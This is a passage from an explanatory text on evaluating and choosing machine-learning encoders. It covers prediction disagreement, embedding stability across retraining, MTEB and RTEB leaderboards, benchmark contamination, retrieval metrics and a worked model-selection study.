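| Procrustes fit | 0.950 | 0.941 | No |
| Organization of the units | 0.958 | 0.502 | Yes |
| Accuracy on strongly blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% | Yes |

A user who only wants to replace one network with another may not care how its units are organized. The results on blurred digits are more relevant, because the two groups behaved differently on them and the three standard scores did not reveal this. However, the difference is only 3.6 points, in small networks on an easy task.

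In a more extreme case, Bertram and colleagues used recordings from mouse visual cortex to compare samples of neurons spread across the whole population with samples concentrated in a few groups of similar neurons. The correlation-based scores generally stayed near their maximum for both, but in one set of recordings the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour readout fell from 0.80 to 0.20. Anyone planning to use that readout would have learned much more from testing it than from the similarity scores.

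Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, take the opposite view, that the choice of score matters little if the task is hard enough. They distinguish weak alignment, in which a linear formula converts one network's activations into the other's, from strong alignment, in which individual units match up to a change of scale. Their theorem concerns two networks that are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers. It holds that at least a share

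m / d

of the units in the first of those layers must match one to one. Here d is the number of units in the layer, and m is the smallest number of them that any network of that design needs to solve the task to a given standard.

The proof relies on the nonlinear step between layers. If that step is ReLU, as in the sparse autoencoders above, each unit's response has a kink at zero. A linear conversion can't remove the kink, so the two networks must have their kinks in the same places for both layers to stay aligned.

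If a task needs 80 units and the layer has 100, at least 80 percent must match. With 1,000 units, the guaranteed match falls to 8 percent. The theory is therefore most convincing for networks with little spare capacity. The networks in the digit experiment probably had far more units than the task required, so the results don't conflict with the theory. Many large encoders may also have far more units than they need. The basic theorem also assumes exact weak alignment, although Yamins and Nayebi extend it to approximate cases.

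### Counting changed predictions

The most direct way to test a replacement is to run both systems on the same inputs and compare their choices. For N inputs, prediction disagreement is

d = (number of inputs with different predictions) / N.

Suppose an email program and its retrained version each sort 1,000 messages, and both get 900 right:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
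| Old version right | 840 | 60 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 |

Accuracy is 90 percent before and after the update, but 120 of the 1,000 messages get a different decision, so the disagreement is 12 percent. If the messages were loan applications, a routine update would change the outcome for 120 people. The total loss can also change. If the 60 errors that only the old version makes are false alarms, with a loss of 1 each, and the 60 that only the new version makes are misses, with a loss of 10 each, the loss from these errors rises from 60 to 600.

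Error rates limit how much two models can disagree. With error rates e₁ and e₂,

|e₁ − e₂| ≤ d ≤ min(e₁ + e₂, 1).

Two models that are each 90 percent accurate can disagree on anywhere from 0 to 20 percent of cases. A disagreement rate of 5 percent may be low for a hard task with many classes and high for an easy yes-or-no task. Some researchers therefore rescale disagreement so that 0 is the lowest and 1 the highest value possible given the two models' error rates.

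Unlike CKA, the disagreement rate d limits how much the average loss can differ between two systems. The systems incur the same loss wherever they make the same choice, so their average losses differ by at most d times the largest difference in loss that a single changed choice can make. If that largest difference is 10, a disagreement rate of 0.1 percent limits the change in average loss to 0.01. A rate of 12 percent allows a change of up to 1.2, which is more than the loss from always acting in the first section's example.

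The guarantee covers only inputs like the ones in the test. Klabunde and colleagues warn that two models may agree because the test cases are easy, and that out-of-distribution inputs tend to reveal differences. The test should also use the readouts that will be deployed, as when choosing a checkpoint.

With more than two versions, pairwise disagreement understates how many cases are uncertain. The stable core is the share of inputs on which all versions agree. If a yes-or-no classifier has three versions and each pair disagrees on 12 percent of inputs, every disputed input is counted in two of the three pairs. The disputed share is therefore half of 36 percent, or 18 percent, and the stable core is 82 percent.

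### Stability when the embedding size changes

The most accurate version of an encoder isn't necessarily the most stable. Schumacher, Reichelt and Strohmaier (2026), in *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings*, tested this on networks such as citations between papers or links between people. A node embedding gives each paper or person a vector, which a readout can use to predict its category or missing links. They used five embedding methods on seven datasets, with vectors of 4 to 4,096 numbers. For nearly every combination, they trained 30 embeddings on the same data with the same settings, so the embeddings differed only because of randomness in training.

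Accuracy hardly varied between runs with the same vector size. It usually rose as the vectors grew and then levelled off, although very large vectors often reduced it for GraphSAGE and VERSE. Embeddings and predictions generally became more stable with larger vectors for node2vec and ASNE, but GraphSAGE was often most stable at an intermediate size.

To compare the two goals, the researchers resampled the 30 runs 10,000 times and checked each time whether the most stable size was also within one percentage point of the best accuracy. For most combinations of method, dataset and stability measure, the answer was almost always the same across resamples, but it varied so much between combinations that no general rule emerged. A developer who chose the size by accuracy would only sometimes get the most stable embeddings.

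Stability in predictions agreed with accuracy more often than the other kinds of stability did, but not after disagreement was rescaled for error rates. Part of the agreement may therefore be automatic, because accurate models have less room to disagree with each other. Most training settings were tuned at 128 dimensions and reused for other sizes, which could have favoured some sizes.

Stability measures can also differ widely on the same embeddings. One measure compares the lists of each node's nearest neighbours, and another compares the node's similarities to those neighbours. For most methods, the similarity measure was often close to its maximum of 1 while the neighbour-list measure was well below it. The similarities had barely changed, but the neighbours were often different. Evaluating a recommender that shows people their nearest neighbours would require the neighbour-list measure.

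A model can also be stable because it has learned nothing. On link prediction, ASNE was about as accurate as a readout that always predicts a link. Some of its readouts did always predict a link, and any two of those agree perfectly. The analysis of prediction stability excludes these results.

According to Schumacher and colleagues, an earlier study of word vectors by Leszczynski and colleagues (2020) found that predictions became more stable as the vectors grew, up to a plateau between 200 and 400 dimensions. The node embedding results show that this doesn't hold for every method, so a developer can't assume that larger vectors will make predictions more stable across retraining.

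### Why one trained model is not enough

All of these stability measures require at least two models. Žliobaitė (2026) argues in *What Do Learned Models Measure?* that this is unavoidable. Testing one model can establish that it is accurate, states its confidence reliably and tolerates noise, but not that a model from another run of the same training process would give the same answers. This matters most when people treat a model's output as a measurement, because two sound instruments should agree on what they measure.

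Žliobaitė trained two linear models to estimate temperature from partly different sets of chemical sensors, then tested them on later data. The models had similar errors, similarly reliable confidence intervals and similar sensitivity to noise, but the difference between their estimates changed systematically with the true temperature. Suppose one thermometer reads two degrees too high in cold weather and two too low in hot weather, and another does the opposite. Their average squared errors are equal, yet their readings differ by four degrees at both extremes. When the weather goes from cold to hot, the first shows a rise four degrees too small and the second shows one four degrees too large.

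This is one small example, and the two models differed in their inputs, not just their random seeds, so it is partly a matter of judgment whether they count as versions of the same instrument. The node embeddings are better evidence about plain retraining because only the randomness changed between runs.

Žliobaitė recommends training several versions, reporting how much they disagree and preferring a more stable process even if it is slightly less accurate. Training several versions takes little compute for a readout but a lot for a large encoder. A team replacing an encoder already has two versions to compare, but the comparison shows only how that replacement differs, not how much the next one will. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. If every retrained version of a cancer classifier relies on the same hospital's staining, they can all agree and still be wrong about the same patients.

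## Text-embedding leaderboards and choosing a search model

An organisation choosing a model to search its documents may have hundreds of text-embedding models to compare, and will probably start with a public leaderboard. These models turn each document and query into a vector, and the search engine returns the documents whose vectors are most similar to the query's. Leaderboards rank the models by their performance on downstream tasks, which is a much better guide than training loss. But a public ranking doesn't reflect the organisation's own documents, its queries or the harm it would suffer from a bad result.

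### How MTEB works

The standard leaderboard is the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which Muennighoff and colleagues introduced in 2022. It tests frozen encoders on several types of task, each with its own main metric. Baidya (2026), in *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, lists eight:

| Task type | What the vectors are for | Main metric |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Finding the documents relevant to a query | nDCG@10 |
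| Reranking | Reordering a short list of candidates | Mean average precision |
| Classification | Predicting a label with a simple readout | Accuracy |
| Clustering | Grouping similar texts without labels | V-measure |
| Pair classification | Deciding whether two texts are duplicates | Average precision |
| Semantic similarity | Matching human ratings of how alike two sentences are | Rank correlation |
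| Bitext mining | Finding a sentence's translation | F1 |
| Summarization | Matching human ratings of summaries | Rank correlation |

Average precision is higher when the right answers come early in a ranked list. V-measure is high when each cluster contains a single class and each class falls in a single cluster. The current English version of MTEB has 41 datasets and leaves out bitext mining. The multilingual version, *MMTEB*, has more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages.

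MTEB reports two averages, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define in *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings*. Mean (Task) averages the scores for all the datasets. Mean (Task Type) first averages the scores within each type of task and then averages those results. The English version has ten retrieval datasets and only one summarization dataset, which makes up 1/41 of Mean (Task) but 1/7 of Mean (Task Type), where it counts as much as all ten retrieval datasets together.

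The choice of average can reverse a ranking. Suppose a benchmark has four retrieval datasets and one summarization dataset:

| Model | Score on each retrieval dataset | Summarization score | Mean by task | Mean by task type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 20 | 52 | 40 |
| Q | 55 | 35 | 51 | 45 |

Model P has a higher average score than model Q when each task counts equally, but a lower one when each task type counts equally. An organisation that only needs search can ignore both averages and choose P because it scores higher on search tasks.

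Two of the models that Zhang and colleagues trained swap ranks in the same way. The first leads by 65.13 to 64.11 when results are averaged by task, but the second leads by 60.64 to 60.60 when they are averaged by type, even though it is four points worse at retrieval. Both averages can also rank the best retrieval model last, which is a more serious problem for an organisation choosing a search model. The table shows three embedding models that Zhang and colleagues made from the same 4-billion-parameter language model and the same collection of training data.

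| Training method | Mean by task | Mean by task type | Retrieval only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks mixed together | 69.10 | 64.27 | 55.03 |
| Retrieval first, then a mixture | 68.19 | 63.93 | 51.51 |
| One model per task type, then merged | 65.67 | 61.13 | 57.23 |

Scores are also comparable only if the tests were the same. Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025) explain in *Maintaining MTEB* that the project records the version of each task, dataset, model and piece of evaluation code. For example, when the contributor AlexeyVatolin (2025) cleaned up some classification datasets, the new versions got names ending in ".v2" to keep their scores separate from scores on the old versions. The version of a commercial model is harder to confirm, because users have to trust that the provider keeps serving the same one.

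A model's performance also depends on small details of how people run it. Some models expect a prefix such as "query:" or "passage:" before each text, while others need an instruction before the query only. Models in the BGE family scored well below their developers' figures until MTEB's maintainers added support for prefixes. The leaderboard once relied on developers' self-reported scores, but it now uses a central collection of verified results. An organisation whose search engine leaves out the prefix a model expects can't count on matching the model's leaderboard performance.

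### What nDCG@10 rewards

The main retrieval metric is nDCG@10, or normalized discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. The evaluator starts by adding up the relevance of the ten results, with less weight for lower ranks:

DCG@10 = Σ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for i from 1 to 10.

Here relᵢ is the relevance of the result at rank i. In the simplest case, relevance is 1 or 0. The weight is 1 at rank 1, 0.631 at rank 2, 0.387 at rank 5 and 0.289 at rank 10. Dividing the DCG by the DCG of the best possible order gives nDCG@10, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

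Suppose two documents are relevant to a query. The best order puts them first and second, which gives a DCG of 1.631. Model A ranks one of them first and leaves the other out of the top ten, so its nDCG@10 is 1/1.631, or 0.613. Model B ranks them fourth and fifth, so its nDCG@10 is (0.431 + 0.387)/1.631, or 0.501. Two other common metrics are recall@10, the share of relevant documents that appear in the top ten results, and reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document.

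| Model | Ranks of the relevant documents | nDCG@10 | Recall@10 | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, missing | 0.613 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 4, 5 | 0.501 | 1 | 0.25 |

Model A is better for a shopper who clicks on the first suitable product, while Model B is better for a lawyer who reads all ten results and could lose a case by missing a precedent. If each missed document has a loss of 10 and the order of the results doesn't matter, A's loss is 10 and B's is 0, although A has the higher nDCG@10.

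The same applies to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes an answer from the search results. The language model can use only the documents that the search returns, so Baidya considers recall the most directly relevant metric. nDCG also doesn't measure redundancy, according to hamel.dev's *P2*, notes from a talk on evaluating these systems. If an answer requires two facts and the first two results both contain the same one, nDCG@10 can be perfect while half of the answer is missing.

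### Contamination and RTEB

A model can also score well on a public benchmark because it was fitted to that benchmark. In the simplest case, its training data contained the test questions and answers. More often, developers train on other examples from the same source, since many benchmark datasets come with a training set. They can also try many settings and release the version with the best score, which tunes the model to the benchmark without training on it.

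MTEB's maintainers track how much a model's training data overlaps with the benchmark using what they call a zero-shot score:

z = 1 − (benchmark datasets the model trained on / all benchmark datasets).

E5-mistral-7b-instruct scores 95 percent on this measure and still performs well across tasks. But on the older English benchmark, Chung and colleagues found that the highest-ranking models reached their positions by training on benchmark tasks. The measure depends on developers disclosing their training data. At first, the leaderboard showed only models that scored 100 percent or whose developers had not disclosed their data, so it hid strong models whose developers had been honest. The maintainers dropped this filter after users objected.

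Contamination can also come from the language models on which many embedding models are now built. In November 2026, Qin, Xie and colleagues reported in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* that some language models could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers before any fine-tuning. The models' ranking changed when they received no credit for leaked examples. That study covers language benchmarks in general. For retrieval, the database company Chroma asked language models to write new queries for nine public datasets, and the models reproduced existing queries, word for word or with slight changes.

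MongoDB notes that the model Jina-v2-code scores 0.41 on the code-search dataset CoSQA, while its rivals score between 0.28 and 0.33, and considers this a sign of overfitting. The suspicion is reasonable, but MongoDB sells one of the rival models. Overfitting may also partly explain why scores at the top of the leaderboard are so close. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, reports that more than 400 models on MTEB differ only marginally, which suggests either overfitting or a benchmark that has become too easy.

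In October 2025, Hugging Face, the company that hosts MTEB, launched the Retrieval Embedding Benchmark (RTEB). InfoQ (2025) described it as a response to the "generalization gap" between public scores and performance in real use. RTEB covers fields such as law, finance, healthcare and code, and combines open datasets with private ones that developers can't train on. Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* sets a minimum of 1,000 documents and 50 queries per dataset.

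A model that has overfitted to public data should do worse on the private datasets. A drop alone doesn't prove overfitting, because the private datasets may be harder. If most models fall from 70 to 60 and one falls from 75 to 55, only that model's extra 10-point drop is suspicious. MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* leaderboard page has temporarily removed the private scores. Since a change to MTEB's code, its average and ranking have used only the public datasets, so users can't currently see the gap that RTEB was meant to reveal.

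The closest substitute is to compare scores on familiar and unfamiliar public datasets. Zhang and colleagues did this for the existing 7-billion-parameter model BGE-en-ICL and for models they built from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B. They trained their models on BGE-en-ICL's training data, minus three datasets for which MTEB has no separate training set. They trained one model on all the remaining data and made another by training two copies on half the data each and merging their weights, using the same total compute.

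| Model | MTEB English, all tasks | MTEB English, retrieval | RTEB, open datasets | MTEB code search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-en-ICL | 69.46 | 55.10 | 56.51 | 59.67 |
| Qwen3-4B, all data at once | 69.10 | 55.03 | 60.52 | 65.19 |
| Qwen3-4B, two halves merged | 68.92 | 54.77 | 61.34 | 66.54 |

The order on the English benchmark is the reverse of the order on the other two. The differences in the first two columns are too small to mean much, so this is weak evidence that MTEB ranks the models backwards. The results show more clearly that models with almost the same MTEB score can differ by nearly five points on less familiar data. Contamination could explain that gap, but BGE-en-ICL also started from a different language model, which could explain it too.

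### What a single vector can't represent

Some searches are impossible for any model that gives each document a single vector. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number of dimensions in the vectors limits how many different sets of documents can appear as the top results.

This is easiest to see with vectors of two numbers. If the search engine compares only their directions, each document is a point on a circle, and the two documents closest to any query are neighbours on that circle. Ten documents form 45 pairs, but only 10 are neighbours, so no query can return any of the other 35 as its top two results, however good the encoder is.

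Longer vectors allow more combinations, but every fixed length has a limit. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) explains that this limit depends on the sign rank of a table with queries as rows and documents as columns, where each cell is plus if the document is relevant and minus if it isn't. The sign rank is the lowest rank of any matrix of numbers with the same pattern of signs. A bigger model with vectors of the same length has the same limit.

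Weller and colleagues also built a dataset called LIMIT, whose queries are very simple but require many different combinations of documents. Even the best embedding models failed on it. Their vectors may still contain the needed information, because ranking by similarity is a very restricted way to use them. Other designs relax this restriction: a multi-vector model keeps one vector for each token, and a reranker re-scores a short list of candidates more carefully than a first search can. An organisation whose users often need unusual combinations of documents should include such systems in its comparison, along with ordinary keyword search.

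### A model-choice study

Baidya's July 2026 study compares six models by retrieval quality, speed and cost, much as an organisation choosing one might. The table gives nDCG@10 on four public English datasets and the median time per query.

| Model | FiQA (finance) | NFCorpus (medicine) | SciFact (science) | TREC-COVID | Average | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T3EM (commercial) | 0.582 | 0.409 | 0.762 | 0.799 | 0.638 | 232 ms |
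| Multilingual E5-large | 0.438 | 0.341 | 0.704 | 0.702 | 0.546 | 31 ms |
| E5-large | 0.411 | 0.374 | 0.722 | 0.646 | 0.538 | 31 ms |
| BGE-M3 | 0.366 | 0.294 | 0.650 | – | 0.437 | 31 ms |
| Multilingual MPNet | 0.174 | 0.172 | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.243 | 17 ms |
| LaBSE | 0.069 | 0.155 | 0.378 | 0.151 | 0.188 | 17 ms |

T3EM was best on every dataset, but it was more than seven times slower than the next three models, and one query in twenty took longer than 575 milliseconds. It also costs $0.025 per million tokens, while the others are free to download.

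For organisations that don't yet know their requirements, Baidya recommends multilingual E5-large. Its average score is only 0.008 higher than E5-large's, and that lead comes from TREC-COVID, which has just 50 queries. On the other three datasets, E5-large averages 0.502 and multilingual E5-large 0.494. If the difference between two models on a single query has a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95 percent interval for a 50-query average extends about 0.08 either way. That is more than the 0.056 gap on TREC-COVID, so the two models could easily be equally good. BGE-M3's average isn't comparable with the others because it leaves out TREC-COVID, on which four of the other five models scored above their own average.

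The study also includes models that are good at one task and bad at another. Multilingual MPNet and LaBSE, the two weakest search models, learned mainly to recognize sentences with the same meaning. In the older MTEB results that Baidya reprints, multilingual MPNet has the best score on six of ten similarity datasets (although the text describes another model, ST5, as the best at similarity). In the same results, LASER2 has the lowest overall average but the best score on one classification dataset. These examples show that no single model is best at everything, but not how closely performance on different tasks is related in general. Baidya tested T3EM only on retrieval.

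Baidya asked whether models that can read more text at once retrieve better, but never varied that length limit separately from the model. The advice to use long-context models for long documents is therefore an inference rather than a measured result. It seems likely to be right, because most models silently ignore any text beyond a fixed length.

The evidence on chunking (splitting documents into pieces before encoding them) is more direct. All six models reached at least 95 percent of their best score with 32-token chunks, and longer chunks brought no further gains. At 16 tokens, splitting where the topic changes scored higher than splitting at a fixed length, by 0.090 for T3EM and 0.075 for multilingual E5-large. Those gains are almost as large as T3EM's overall lead of 0.092 over multilingual E5-large. With chunks shorter than 16 tokens, quality fell sharply for every model. Since 32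 tokens is only about 22 words, an organisation with long contracts or manuals should repeat the test on its own documents.

### Predicting scores from neighbours

Full benchmarks take a lot of computing time, so a cheaper sign of a good model would be useful. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, tested whether good models arrange matching texts, such as questions and their answers, in similar ways. For each pair, they found the ten nearest neighbours of each text and divided the number of shared neighbours by the number that appeared in either list. If the lists share six neighbours, the overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. They then compared the overlap with MTEB scores across 25 models, or fewer for WebFAQ. These are the results without prompts:

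| Dataset | Task | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Tatoeba, 10 languages | Finding translations | 0.89 to 0.97 |
| ARCChallenge | Retrieval | 0.89 |
| WebFAQ, 12 languages | Retrieval | 0.86 to 0.95 |
| WebFAQ, English | Retrieval | 0.62 |
| SummEval | Summarization | 0.64 |
| RTE3, 4 languages | Pair classification | −0.23 to 0.39 |

The measure failed on RTE3 because the texts in the test pairs contradict each other, and a model scores well by keeping them apart. Myntti and colleagues also measured how strongly the differences between paired texts were concentrated in a few directions. This second measure worked better on RTE3, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.71, but on WebFAQ its correlations ranged from −0.16 to 0.76, depending on the language.

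The neighbour measure is a good guide to retrieval scores across a wide range of models. It would be less helpful when an organisation makes its final choice among a few strong candidates. The 25 models had average MTEB scores from 35 to 71, and a high correlation is much easier to get over that range than among the best five. The measure also requires matching pairs of texts, and an organisation that has such pairs can test retrieval directly.

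### From a leaderboard to a choice

Common benchmarks are still the best place to start. They test every model on the same data, whereas developers running their own tests could choose datasets that suit their models. Few organisations could match MTEB's coverage of hundreds of models in dozens of languages, to which more than 170 people have contributed.

Common benchmarks can also take little compute to run. *HAKARI-Bench* (Tateno, 2026) reduced 35 retrieval benchmarks to small test sets and ranked 55 search systems. Its rankings had correlations of 0.97 to 0.98 with those of three larger benchmarks on shared models and tasks. Small tests are therefore good enough for making a shortlist, although they also reproduce any effects of contamination on the rankings.

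Tateno's work also shows why shortlisted models need further testing before a final choice. Many organisations save memory by shortening their vectors or storing each number as a single bit, and a model's score at full precision may not hold after this compression. How well a model tolerated single-bit storage depended on how its developers had trained it; its size and vector length didn't explain the differences. MTEB also doesn't test for social bias, so it would not have revealed the gender gaps in the recruitment embeddings.

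A report on a search model should therefore include:

- the exact model version, or the date of use for a commercial service, with the vector length and precision
- the prompts or prefixes for queries and documents
- the chunking method and the type of search index, since fast indexes can miss some of the nearest vectors
- the benchmark version, and which of its datasets the model trained on
- a score for each task and dataset as well as any average
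- the uncertainty of each difference between models, because small gaps can be noise, as they often were in the sparse-autoencoder benchmarks
- the typical and slowest query times, and the cost of encoding the whole collection
- results on the organisation's own queries

An evaluator can estimate the uncertainty in the difference between two models' scores by drawing a new sample of queries from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the difference. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the difference depends on which queries were in the test.

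The test on the organisation's own queries matters most. It should use a random sample of real queries and run each shortlisted model with its intended settings. People who know the documents then judge all the models' results, mixed together and with the models' names removed. If they judged only one model's results, relevant documents found only by other models would count as mistakes. The metric should reflect the harm that errors cause.

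An organisation without a record of past queries can have a language model write some from its documents, as Chroma recommends. Embedding models can't have memorised queries about private documents, but the invented queries may be closer to the documents' wording than real ones would be. Roig generates the documents too, from a database of invented facts, so that the right answer to every question is known in advance. Roig treats passing this test as a minimum requirement, since a system that can't find facts in these artificial documents will fail on real ones. Passing doesn't guarantee that the system will work in practice.
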